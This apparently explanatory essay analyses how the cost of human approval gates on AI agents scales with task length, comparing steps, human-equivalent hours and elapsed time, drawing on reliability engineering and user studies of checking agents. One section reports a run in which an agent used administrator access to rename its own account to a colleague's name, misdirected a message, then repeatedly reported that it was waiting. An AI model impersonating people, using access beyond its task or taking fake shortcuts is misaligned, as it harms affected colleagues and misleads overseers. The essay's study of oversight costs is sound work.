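# Steps, human hours or elapsed time: choosing the unit in which the cost of human approval of AI agents is measured

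## What an approval gate costs, and three ways to say how long a task is

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by taking an action, looking at the result and choosing the next action. The model produces only text, so a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action named in the text and feeds the result back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A tool call is one action carried out by the harness, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. A step is one action by the agent, normally one tool call.

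An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person allows, refuses or changes its next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself (`npm test`). The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to a less strict mode, or refuse. If the developer gives a reason for refusing, the agent takes it into account and continues. A refusal without a reason normally ends the agent's turn. The harness enforces the gate, so the model cannot bypass it through anything it writes.

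Most sessions no longer start in manual mode, where the agent asks the person for approval every time. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the company's reasons and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Manual mode remains the easiest place to see what an approval gate does.

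Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a failing test (an invented example). The agent reads four files, edits two, runs the tests three times and pushes the result to the company's shared repository, which makes ten steps. Reading needs no approval in Manual mode, so the agent asks her to approve only the other six, the gated actions. If she picks "don't ask again" at the first test run, the other two test runs need no approval and the six gated actions become four, though the agent does the same work in the same ten steps.

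### The parts of gated cost

Gated cost is the extra cost of running a task with approval gates instead of without them. It has four parts, which fit into one line if everything is in minutes of a person's time:

$$G = A + wD + R - E$$

$A$ is the reviewer's active time, spent reading the prompt, working out what the command would do, deciding, and returning to the interrupted work. $D$ is the time the agent stands idle between asking and getting an answer. A reviewer who has just left for lunch may hold up a run for an hour but spend only ten seconds on the approval. The weight $w$ is how much a minute of delay matters relative to a minute of the reviewer's attention. It is close to zero if nobody needs the result before morning, and much higher if a colleague is waiting for it. Delay also affects which tasks people can hand over to an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges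 that under the older default, a developer could not start a large task and walk away.

$R$ is rework. Some of it follows a refusal, when the agent has to find another route. The rest follows an error that somebody approved, or that no gate covered, and that was discovered late. Late discovery seems to be common. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the step where each first went wrong. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of their two collections, the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Work done in between may have to be discarded. No human checked the consistency of the model's tracing, so these figures are approximate.

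$E$ is the cost of the errors that the gates prevent, and it enters with a minus sign. It is the reason to have gates and the hardest part to estimate. In 31 of the same 95 failed runs, the annotation lists human review among the controls that would have seen the fault and been able to act on it. That judgement is untested and assumes an attentive reviewer. In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one approval prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. Still, a fall of that size within a session suggests that each gate does not add a fixed amount to $E$.

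In the invented repair job, $G$ depends heavily on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how much delay counts. Suppose each of the six approvals takes the developer 20 seconds, so $A$ is 2 minutes. She answers each prompt after 5 minutes, so $D$ is 30 minutes, and rework averages 3 minutes. Suppose also that without gates, one run in ten contains a mistake that takes two hours to repair. A reviewer who catches 90% of these mistakes saves an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If delay doesn't count ($w = 0$), $G$ is then −5.8 minutes, so the gates save more time than they take. At the testers' 13.6% catch rate, the saving falls to 1.6 minutes and $G$ rises to 3.4. If delay counts in full ($w = 1$), both values of $G$ rise by 30 minutes, which is more than all the other terms combined.

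Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a study from the company Scale AI, give a similar list of three costs of stopping an agent's work to ask a person a question: interruption (the person's switch of attention and mental load), latency (the work stands still until the answer comes) and trust (too many questions reduce the user's confidence). Their agent asks because it lacks information, whereas a gate stops the agent because a rule requires it. The first two costs still apply to a gate, as $A$ and $D$. Their list leaves out rework, and they measure the benefit of asking separately, as the gain in task success. On one set of tasks from which they had deleted two pieces of necessary information, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 38.7%, and on 41.9 percentage points more when it could ask. But another language model answered the questions in place of a user, so no person was interrupted. Pu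 and colleagues leave weighing the benefit against the cost to future work.

The formula measures cost per run, so it has no term for trust, which does its damage after the run is over. A developer tired of prompts loosens the rules, and the next task runs with fewer gates or none. Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with this. They show that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. The figures don't prove the explanation, because some of those users will have judged the commands harmless.

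### Three units of length

Models of gated cost usually put the length of the task on the horizontal axis, and there are three common ways to state it.

The first is the number of steps, but people define a step differently. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) count calls to the language model in *TheAgentCompany*, a set of 175 test tasks in a simulated software firm. One call can lead to several tool calls or none, and a conversation turn is another unit again.

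Human-equivalent hours are the time a skilled person would need to do the task unaided. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses this unit for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, including waiting. The developer's agent might need 4 minutes if nobody had to approve anything. With six approval prompts that each wait 5 minutes for an answer, the same run takes 34 minutes. Wall-clock time therefore already includes the approval delay, which is one of the things the curve is supposed to predict. Ungated runtime, here 4 minutes, is the cleaner measure for the horizontal axis.

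There is also a narrower count, which leaves out most of what an agent does and keeps only consequential actions: steps that change something outside the agent's own workspace or that nobody can easily undo. In the repair job that is the push to the shared repository, one step out of ten. (Other measures exist. Wang and colleagues also list tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, along with the number of sessions and of agents taking part.)

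Human-equivalent hours describe the task and don't change however badly the agent performs, while steps and wall-clock time describe a particular run. The length of a run can differ greatly from the length the task requires. Wang and colleagues give the example of a twenty-operation task that repeated failures stretch to eighty operations. Xu and colleagues found large differences between models on the same 175 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 model calls and finished 30% of the tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 and finished 11%, and the researchers attribute the extra calls to loops and aimless exploring. GPT-4o averaged under 15, partly, they suspect, because it gave up sooner on tasks beyond it. Using those averages to measure task length would wrongly suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash had been given longer tasks.

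A task's length also depends on who does it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 96.4% fewer actions and 88.3% less time than humans on tasks that both completed. Humans therefore took roughly 28 times as many actions as agents but only about 8.5 times as long, so the ratio is more than three times as large in actions as in time.

### One run in every unit

One real run illustrates the differences. Wang and colleagues describe it from the released log of a task in TheAgentCompany. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting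 that it was still waiting. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the false name. Xu and colleagues mention what appears to be the same episode, but say the agent renamed another user. They class it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of the task.

| Measure | This run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 98 | Counted from the log |
| Wall-clock time | 22 minutes | Recorded |
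| Ungated runtime | 22 minutes | Inferred: no person had to approve anything |
| Changes to outside systems | 2 (the renamed account, the misdirected message) | Counted from the log |
| Human-equivalent hours | Not recorded | Perhaps half an hour, as a guess |

The research has no figure for the last row because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to have professionals do the tasks. The half hour is a guess at how long a developer would need to message a colleague, copy a repository and start a server.

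The first row is uncertain too. If the 81 turns of waiting are among the 98 actions, as the account implies, the agent did all its work in the other 17. A strict count of tool calls could be anywhere from 17 to 98, depending on how often the agent used a tool when it reported that it was still waiting.

This run had no approval gates, so the times here are hypothetical and assume the same 20 seconds per approval. A gate before each of the 98 actions would take a reviewer about 33 minutes, longer than the run itself, and most of that time would be spent approving an agent that was doing nothing. Gates on only the two outside changes would take 40 seconds, and the first would have come at the renaming, where the run went wrong. A reviewer might still have approved the renaming, because the request looks odd only to someone who remembers that the task was to talk to Alex Turner. In that case,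 someone would have to change the name back by hand as part of the repair, since returning the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't change the chat system.

Wang and colleagues chose this run because it is vivid. Among the 95 failures they analysed systematically, which come from other collections, 92 involved no action on any shared or outside system. So the run is weak evidence of how common it is for only two of 98 actions to matter, but it shows that the same run can be long, short or nearly empty depending on the unit used to measure it.

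That matters as soon as somebody draws a curve. A common form is

$$G = cL^{a}$$

where $L$ is length, the coefficient $c$ sets how much a task of length one costs, and the exponent $a$ says whether cost grows in proportion to length ($a = 1$), faster or more slowly. (The form suits only cases where the gates cost more than they save, since it cannot go below zero.) The renamed-account run has one gated cost under any given set of rules, but it would sit at 98 on one axis, at 22 on another and at 2 on a third. If the conversion rates between units, such as steps per human-equivalent hour, were the same for every task and every model, a curve drawn in one unit would translate directly into any other. If they vary, a curve fitted to one model's runs may fail for the next model, or for a different kind of work. A stable unit is one in which a single curve, with the same $c$ and the same $a$,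 fits different tasks and different models. No published study appears to have compared the units directly, so the evidence has to come from work done for other purposes. When cost is plotted against length, which length gives the same curve whatever the task and whatever the model?

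## How the choice of unit changes the shape of the cost curve

The cost of gating a run depends mainly on how many approvals it needs and how long each one takes. A simple model multiplies the two and adds the rework:

$$G = n\,s\,(r + wd) + R - E$$

A run has $n$ steps, and the rules send a share $s$ of them to a person, so $ns$ actions are gated. For each gated action, $r$ is the reviewer's active time and $d$ is the time the agent waits for an answer. The weight $w$ on waiting, the expected rework $R$ and the cost $E$ of the errors that the gates prevent are the same as in the earlier formula. For the invented repair job, with $n = 10$ and $s = 0.6$, both formulas give the same cost.

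The cost of the approvals is proportional to the number of steps if $s$, $r$ and $d$ are the same for short and long runs, but they may not be. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" lowers $s$ as the run goes on, and if $s$ falls as $n^{-0.3}$, the cost grows only as $n^{0.7}$. A reviewer needs more time to judge a late step if it requires remembering more of the run's history, and if $r$ grows as $n^{0.2}$, the cost grows as $n^{1.2}$.

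Rework probably grows faster still. Suppose each step has the same small chance $q$ of introducing a fault, and a fault wastes the work done between its appearance and its discovery. A run of $n$ steps then has $qn$ faults on average. If each wastes about $0.67n$ steps, the median gap in Wang and colleagues' larger collection, the expected waste is $0.67qn^2$ steps. With one fault per thousand steps, a 10-step run wastes 0.07 steps on average and a 100-step run wastes 6.7, a hundred times as much. The approximation fails once a run is long enough to contain several faults. Gates that catch a constant fraction of these faults save an amount that also grows as $n^2$, so $G$ could turn negative on long runs if reviewers stayed alert, but Anthropic's testers did not.

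No single power of length describes a sum like that, so it is safer to fit the curve to the cost of the approvals, $ns(r + wd)$, and to estimate $R - E$ separately. The cost of the approvals is also enough to show how a change of unit affects the curve's shape.

### The same data with two exponents

Suppose this cost grows as a power of the number of steps, $cn^b$, and the number of steps grows as a power of the human-equivalent hours, $n = kh^g$. The constant $k$ is the number of steps that a one-hour task takes. Substituting one into the other gives

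$$cn^b = c\,(kh^g)^b = ck^b\,h^{bg}$$

If approving $s$ steps costs $cs^b$, and a task of $h$ human-equivalent hours takes $kh^g$ steps, then the cost in terms of hours is $ck^b h^{bg}$. Suppose $b = 1$, $g = 1.5$, $k = 10$ and $c$ is 6 seconds. A one-hour task takes 10 steps and costs 1 minute, while a four-hour task takes $10 \times 4^{1.5} = 80$ steps and costs 8 minutes. A researcher who plots these costs against steps correctly reports linear growth, and one who plots them against human-equivalent hours correctly reports faster-than-linear growth, because a task four times as long costs eight times as much.

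So an exponent means little without its unit. It also doesn't show which unit is stable. If the same $c$ and $b$ fit all models in steps, then in hours the coefficient is $ck^b$, which changes with each model's $k$, and the exponent is $bg$, which changes with $g$. Steps and hours can therefore both be stable only if the conversion between them is the same for every task and model. The spread in model calls that Xu and colleagues found on identical tasks makes that doubtful.

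An exponent other than 1 also makes the total cost depend on how the work is divided into tasks. With an exponent of 1.5 in hours, a four-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task, but the same work split into four one-hour tasks costs only four times as much. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a model of agent failure in which the division does not matter. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a run that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute, with minutes measured in human task time rather than clock time. An agent then has the same chance of completing one 60-minute task as of completing all six of a set of 10-minute tasks.

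Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in 2026, after later fits suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such fits cannot show whether it does, because each task contributes only one length to the curve. If tasks differ in difficulty, the harder ones tend to fail early and the easier ones remain, so the hazard across the pool falls with time even if it is constant within every task.

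A cost curve can mislead when the long tasks are a different kind of work from the short ones. Suppose, in an invented case, that the short tasks in a collection are one-hour code fixes with 10 approvals of 20 seconds each, and the long ones are four-hour server migrations with 40 approvals of 90 seconds each. Each fix takes 200 seconds of approval time and each migration takes 3,600. Within each kind of task, approval time may be exactly proportional to task length, but a power curve through both kinds has an exponent of about 2.1, because each approval in the long tasks also takes more checking.

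Scatter can bend a curve in the other direction. Suppose cost is exactly proportional to human-equivalent hours, and steps are proportional to hours on average, but with a correlation of only 0.7 on logarithmic axes. An ordinary regression of cost on steps then gives an exponent of 0.49, the square of the correlation. Some of the runs with the most steps are long tasks, but others are short tasks on which the agent took many unnecessary steps, which add nothing to the cost. A researcher might conclude that long runs cost less per step to supervise, when the low exponent only reflects that steps are a noisy substitute for hours.

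### Two models, one task

A second invented example shows what the choice between steps and hours depends on. Model A takes 30 steps to do an hour's worth of human work, and model B takes 10 larger ones. The rules send one step in five to a person, so A needs six approvals per human-equivalent hour and B needs two. The example leaves out waiting ($w = 0$).

If every approval takes 30 seconds, model A requires 180 seconds of approval time per human-equivalent hour and model B requires 60. Both require 6 seconds per step, so steps are the stable unit. But each of B's actions does three times as much work as one of A's, and a reviewer may need three times as long to check it. If B's approvals take 90 seconds each, both models require 180 seconds per human-equivalent hour, while A requires 6 seconds per step and B requires 18, so human-equivalent hours are the stable unit.

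| Time to check one of B's actions | Cost per step (A, B) | Cost per human-equivalent hour (A, B) | Stable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 s, 6 s | 180 s, 60 s | Steps |
| 50 seconds | 6 s, 10 s | 180 s, 100 s | Neither |
| 90 seconds | 6 s, 18 s | 180 s, 180 s | Human-equivalent hours |

The models take the same steps in every row and only the reviewer's behaviour changes, so choosing the unit requires timing the reviewers, not just collecting data about the agents.

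The middle row is perhaps the most realistic, since part of an approval (noticing the prompt, switching to it and back) doesn't depend on the size of the action. Say an approval takes 20 seconds plus 5 seconds for each minute of human work that the action replaces. One of A's actions replaces 2 minutes and takes 30 seconds to check, and one of B's replaces 6 minutes and takes 50 seconds. With one step in five going to a person, the cost in seconds is

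$$4n + 60h = 4\,(n + 15h)$$

A combined unit can count each human-equivalent hour of work as 15 extra steps. Model A takes 30 steps per hour, which makes 45 units, and its approval takes 180 seconds. Model B takes 10 steps per hour, which makes 25 units, and its approval takes 100 seconds. Both models need 4 seconds per unit, although their times per step and per hour differ. Two models don't prove much, because a sum with two free weights can match any two costs. A third model with 20 steps per hour would test the unit, and its approval should take 140 seconds if the unit holds.

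### How reliability engineers choose a time scale

Researchers who study machine failure have worked on a similar problem for decades. An aircraft part's lifetime can be measured by its age, flight hours or landings, and Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, ask which of these, or which combination, makes a good scale.

The closest precedent comes from software. According to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, researchers modelled software failures only in calendar time until 1975, and the form of curve that fitted best changed from project to project. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, switched to execution time, the time the processor spends running the program. Calendar time includes weekends when nobody runs the program and it cannot fail. Lyu reports that the switch greatly simplified the modelling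 and improved the predictions. Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling*, written around 1980, lists more than 20 software systems on which the execution-time model had been extensively tested. Musa was reporting on his own model, though Lyu also cites other researchers for the advantage of execution time.

Musa chose execution time because it tracks the stress that makes software fail. The equivalent for approvals is whatever takes up the reviewer's time. Project managers needed dates, so Musa estimated the remaining testing in execution time and used a separate model to convert it to calendar time. Lyu describes a simpler conversion, between execution time and clock time, which is the elapsed time from the start to the end of a run, excluding periods when the computer is shut down. The conversion rate is constant if the processor spends a constant fraction of its time on the program.

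Software engineers also accept scales other than execution time. Musa's course slides, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, list "natural" units such as transactions, queries and API calls (requests from one program to another). An agent's tool call is much like an API call, so this is a precedent for counting steps. Some models measure reliability as the share of a program's runs that succeed, which Lyu warns can mislead when the runs vary widely in length. Counting steps of very different sizes raises the same problem.

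Statisticians have tried to define what makes a scale good in general. Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, looked for a single scale that gives a simple account of the failures and explains as much of their variation as possible. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh (1993), in *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis*, measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lifetimes divided by their mean. They searched mixtures of operating time and load cycles for the one with the smallest coefficient, and reported that engineers could use such a scale to predict lifetimes accurately across a wide range of operating conditions.

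Gertsbakh's memoir of his co-author, *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, gives an invented example of the benefit of combining two units. A quarter of a set of devices fail after 1,000 operating hours and 5,000 cycles, half after 3,000 hours and 3,000 cycles, and a quarter after 5,000 hours and 1,000 cycles. An engineer who must prevent every failure and counts only hours has to replace each device just before 1,000 hours, which costs $1 per hour of operation at $1,000 per replacement. But hours and cycles add up to 6,000 at every failure, so an engineer who replaces each device just before that sum reaches 6,000 pays an average of only $0.47 per hour. As with $n + 15h$, a weighted sum of the two counts works for every device, while neither count works alone.

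A small coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee a good scale. In the doctoral thesis *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, Duchesne (1999) points out that transforming the scale changes the coefficient. In Gertsbakh's example, lifetimes in hours have a coefficient of 0.47 and their square roots have one of 0.26, although taking square roots adds no information. Duchesne does prove that choosing the scale with the smallest coefficient finds the right one for one broad family of cases. Anyone comparing units for gated cost should still score them by the error in predicted minutes of cost, because a minute of cost means the same thing whichever measure of length is on the axis.

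Duchesne's own criterion is stricter. He calls a time scale ideal if a device's age on that scale is enough to determine its chance of having survived so far, however its owner used it. Two cars of the same age on an ideal scale have the same chance of having survived, even if one made short city trips and the other long motorway journeys. For gated cost, a stable unit must meet an equivalent condition, which researchers can check. Once they know a run's length in that unit, also knowing which model ran it or what kind of task it was must not improve their prediction of its cost.

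Duchesne demonstrates the check on 30 steel specimens, using Kordonsky and Gertsbakh's published data on how long they lasted under six different mixes of high-stress and low-stress cycles. The coefficient of variation was smallest on a scale that counted one high-stress cycle as 6.77 low-stress cycles, and Duchesne's other methods gave ratios between 6.6 and 7.0. When he plotted the lifetimes on that scale against the mix of cycles, they had roughly the same spread for every mix, so the mix gave no further information about lifetime.

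Thirty specimens were enough in the steel data because the ratio of high-stress to low-stress cycles ranged from 0.05 to 18. In Duchesne's simulations, samples of 100 were far too small when all the items had similar use. Similarly, runs from models that all take about 20 steps per human-equivalent hour cannot show whether the cost depends on steps or hours. A curve in either unit will fit those runs and predict well until a new model takes 5 or 100 steps per hour.

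Duchesne assumes that usage is external, meaning that it doesn't depend on how close the device is to failing. A car's mileage more or less meets this condition, but the number of steps in an agent's run doesn't, because an agent takes more steps when it has difficulty, and a refusal at a gate can make it take a longer route. Human-equivalent hours are external, since nothing that happens in the run can change them. Duchesne leaves usage measures that depend on the device's condition to further research, so for steps his criterion can serve as a guide, but no theorem supports it.

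A finding from medical statistics is a reason to compare units even where theory predicts they will agree. Studies that follow patients can count time from birth or from entry into the study, and statisticians had identified conditions under which both scales should give similar results. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (Chalise and Chicken, 2015) compared the two scales on a large collection of data sets and found that their results could differ even when those conditions appeared to hold.

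### A test for a stable unit

These ideas combine into a test that a researcher could run with a log of gated runs. The log has to record, for each run, the number of steps, the human-equivalent hours of the task, the ungated runtime and the time the reviewer spent on each approval. The gating rules should be the same throughout, since a change in $s$ would look like a change in the model. For each unit, the researcher fits one curve to all the runs together:

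$$\log(\text{cost}) = \log c + a \log L + \text{error}$$

Next, the researcher refits the curve with a separate $c$ and $a$ for each model, and then for each kind of task. In a stable unit, the separate values barely differ from the shared ones and hardly improve the fit. If only $c$ differs between models, the unit is still usable, because a few timed runs of a new model are enough to find its $c$. If $a$ differs as well, finding it takes runs of many different lengths, and the first forecasts for long tasks will be the least accurate.

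The fairest way to compare the units is to leave one model out, fit a curve in each unit to the others, and predict the review time for the missing model's runs. Suppose the researcher has timed reviews only for model A from the example, and model B is about to arrive. The steps curve predicts 60 seconds of review per human-equivalent hour of B's work, and the hours curve predicts 180. If review actually takes 60 or 180 seconds, one curve is exactly right and the other is wrong by a factor of three. If it takes 100, the steps curve is too low by a factor of 1.7 and the hours curve too high by a factor of 1.8, which is a good reason to try a combined unit. The researcher can then repeat the test with one kind of task left out, since a unit that works across models may still fail when the work changes from coding to bookkeeping.

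Repeated runs of the same task address the problem of pooled data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes using them to study failure rates, and they also suit the study of costs. The human-equivalent hours are fixed within a task, but the number of steps varies between runs and between models. If the reviewer's time rises with the number of steps across runs of the same task, hours alone cannot be the stable unit. If the reviewer's time stays level, the differences in step count are mostly noise.

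A unit that passes could still be of little use, because anyone deciding whether to gate a task, or how many reviewers to have on duty, needs to know the task's length before the run starts. Nobody knows the number of steps or the ungated runtime until the agent has finished, but an experienced person can roughly estimate human-equivalent hours in advance. With Musa's two-stage method, an organisation can estimate the hours, convert them into steps at the model's usual rate, and read the cost off a curve in steps. Errors in the estimate and the conversion then compound. If the conversion is off by a factor of two, the predicted cost is off by a factor of two when $b = 1$ and by 2.3 when $b = 1.2$.

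The unit should also be hard to inflate, at least if buyers or regulators will use it to compare models. Suppose a developer changes model A to read files in smaller pieces, so that it takes 60 steps per human-equivalent hour instead of 30. Reading needs no approval, so the reviewer still spends 180 seconds per human-equivalent hour, but review time per step falls from 6 seconds to 3. Human-equivalent hours can be inflated too, since a generous estimator who records a one-hour task as two hours also halves the apparent review time per hour of work. But an estimate made before the run by someone with no stake in the result is harder to inflate than a step count that the agent's developer controls.

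## The case for counting steps

The plainest reason to measure a run in steps is that a reviewer approves actions, not hours or minutes of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers who build agents, gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. The programmer attaches the approval gate to the tool, so every call to it stops the run. The formula for the cost of the approvals, $ns(r + wd)$, therefore already includes the number of steps. Human-equivalent hours and ungated runtime matter only if they change one of the other terms, as hours do when model B's larger actions take longer to check.

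Steps are also easy to count because agent software already records them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export a record of every tool result and an event for each permission decision. The event includes the time, the tool's name, whether the answer was accept or reject, and whether the decision came from a setting, an automatic script or the user. Researchers can use these records to count the steps in a run and find the decisions a person made. The event doesn't include how long the person took, so researchers must get that from another source. Human-equivalent hours are harder to obtain, since somebody must estimate them or pay a professional to do the task.

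Almost all agents make tool calls, whatever their design. When Anthropic studied how thousands of customers use agents through its public API, it analysed individual tool calls to avoid guessing how each customer had built their agent. As a result, it could not see how those calls joined into longer runs. This is a serious gap for a cost curve, which can't be drawn without knowing which calls belong to the same run. Anthropic can reconstruct whole runs only for its own product, Claude Code.

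### Errors per step

Researchers usually model an agent's errors per action as well. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes $N$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.9$ and ten steps, that is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Rework and the errors that gates prevent both depend on how many mistakes the agent makes, so if this model holds, steps are the natural unit for those parts of gated cost too.

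*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the rule with nine models and 10,664 runs of artificial tasks, each requiring a known number of operations that depend on one another. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain and must inspect each link to find the next. A curve of the form $p^N$ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

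Mittal also separated the number of operations from the amount of text the agent has to read and the number of conversation turns, both of which normally grow with it. When the agent received a shortened history, its success fell faster as the operations increased, so the amount of text didn't cause the decline. When it received all the operations in one message instead of one per turn, its success started lower but fell at about the same rate. In these tasks, then, the number of operations mattered much more than the number of turns, which is a reason to define a step by operations rather than turns.

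However, the error rate per step was not constant. In long runs, the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the hidden chain, the open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links and 13% of runs with 16, whereas a constant error rate would give $0.87^2$, or 76%, for 16 links. The tasks were synthetic, and none of the nine models is among the strongest of 2026.

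*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) suggests that such departures occur because a confused agent tends to stay confused, so one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and reports that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. If errors cluster like this, steps may still be the right unit for rework, but the curve of rework against steps has to be fitted to real runs rather than derived from $p^N$.

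### A model that takes steps and returns seconds

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, worked out a full model of human checking in which the length of the task is a number of steps and the cost is in seconds. They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or filling an online shopping cart. The participants mostly followed the same cycle:

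1. Confirm: compare the agent's result with what they had expected.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, go through the agent's actions from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent what it should have done.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step on.

All 40 trials began with a confirmation, 35 went on to a diagnosis and 33 to a correction.

In the model, a task is a sequence of $N$ actions, and action $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The run is correct only if every action so far has succeeded. After a mistake it stays incorrect until a person intervenes, even if later actions succeed. Nobody can tell whether the run is correct without checking it. After each action, the software either lets the agent continue or asks the user to verify the run. If the user finds it correct, all the actions up to that point count as correct. If she finds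 it incorrect, she returns to the last point she verified and inspects the actions one by one until she reaches the first wrong one.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to action $i$ and will next check after action $j$. The expected time from $i$ to the end of the task is

$$T[i,j] = t^{\text{conf}}_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{\text{diag}}_k + t^{\text{corr}}_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{\text{redo}}_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

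Here $t^{\text{conf}}_j$ is the time the user needs to confirm the run at action $j$, which she spends whether or not she finds a mistake. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the actions from $i+1$ to $j$ were right, the product of their success probabilities. If they were, the expected time from $j$ to the end is $V_j$, provided the later checks come at the best possible points. $V_N$ is zero because a successful check after the last action ends the task.

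The sum covers the cases in which an action failed. $F_{im}$ is the probability that the actions from $i+1$ to $m-1$ succeeded and action $m$ failed. The bracket contains the four costs of that failure: inspecting each action from $i+1$ to $m$, telling the agent how to fix $m$, waiting while the agent repeats everything from $m$ to $j$, and continuing from $m-1$, the last action known to be right. The user has to check the repeated actions because they can fail again.

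Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with a success rate of 91% per step, 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect one action and 10 seconds to redo one. Suppose the user first checks after the third action and finds that the first mistake was in the second, which happens with probability $0.91 \times 0.09$, or about 8%. She spends 10 seconds confirming and 6 seconds inspecting two actions, then waits 20 seconds while the agent repeats the second and third. Typing the correction takes extra time, for which the simulation gives no value. The equation also leaves out the time the agent needs to carry out each action the first time, which is the same wherever the checks fall.

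Zhou and colleagues use the equation to place the checks. It can also show how cost grows with the number of steps, provided the checking rule stays fixed. If the user checks after every action, and every action has the same success rate and times, the equation reduces to

$$T = N\,\frac{t^{\text{conf}} + (1-p)\,(t^{\text{diag}} + t^{\text{corr}} + t^{\text{redo}})}{p}$$

because each action takes $1/p$ attempts on average and each failed attempt adds a diagnosis, a correction and a repeat. The cost is exactly proportional to the number of steps. With the image-editing values, and leaving out typing, it is 12.3 seconds per step, so 8 steps cost 98 seconds and 16 cost 196.

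With a single check at the end of the task, the same values give 62 seconds for 8 steps and 187 for 16. Doubling the steps roughly triples the time because a mistake found late leaves more actions to inspect and repeat. The agent, the task and the unit are the same in both calculations, but the exponent is 1 under the earlier checking rule and about 1.6 under this one. A curve plotted against steps therefore holds only for the checking rule that produced it.

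Two features of the model don't carry over directly to approval gates. First, the model's confirmations come after the action. A gate comes before it, so a refusal avoids part of the redo time. Second, the model assumes that a user who checks always recognises a mistake. In the study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials, and reviewers become even less careful when they answer many prompts in a row.

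### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did each kind of task twice with different content, once with a check only at the end and once with checks at the points the model had calculated. The researchers planted an error at a chosen place in these runs and added one run without an error, so that participants would not expect a mistake every time. Because the researchers decided where the errors occurred, the experiment measures the cost of checking and repair but can't show whether errors accumulate with each step.

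With the intermediate checks, the average time to complete a task fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Across both conditions, participants spent 13% of the time confirming and 9% diagnosing, and the agent worked for the other 78%. In the earlier formula, the result depends mostly on how much waiting counts. A user who does something else while the agent works loses only about 54 of the 247 seconds in an average run. Each intermediate confirmation took 38% less time than a confirmation at the end, because the user had fewer recent actions to consider. This is some support for counting steps, but only for confirmations that cover several actions at once.

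The researchers gave each kind of task its own parameters. They set the agent's success rates and times from trial runs and earlier studies, and the users' times from a pilot with ten people.

| | Shopping | Image editing | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Success rate per step | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Agent time per step | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Chance of a run without errors (calculated) | 34% | 32% | 31% |
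| Average time, check only at the end | 273 s | 233 s | 314 s |
| Average time, intermediate checks | 225 s | 216 s | 265 s |
| Extra time per step, check only at the end (calculated) | 14.1 s | 9.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Extra time per step, intermediate checks (calculated) | 8.2 s | 8.0 s | 6.5 s |

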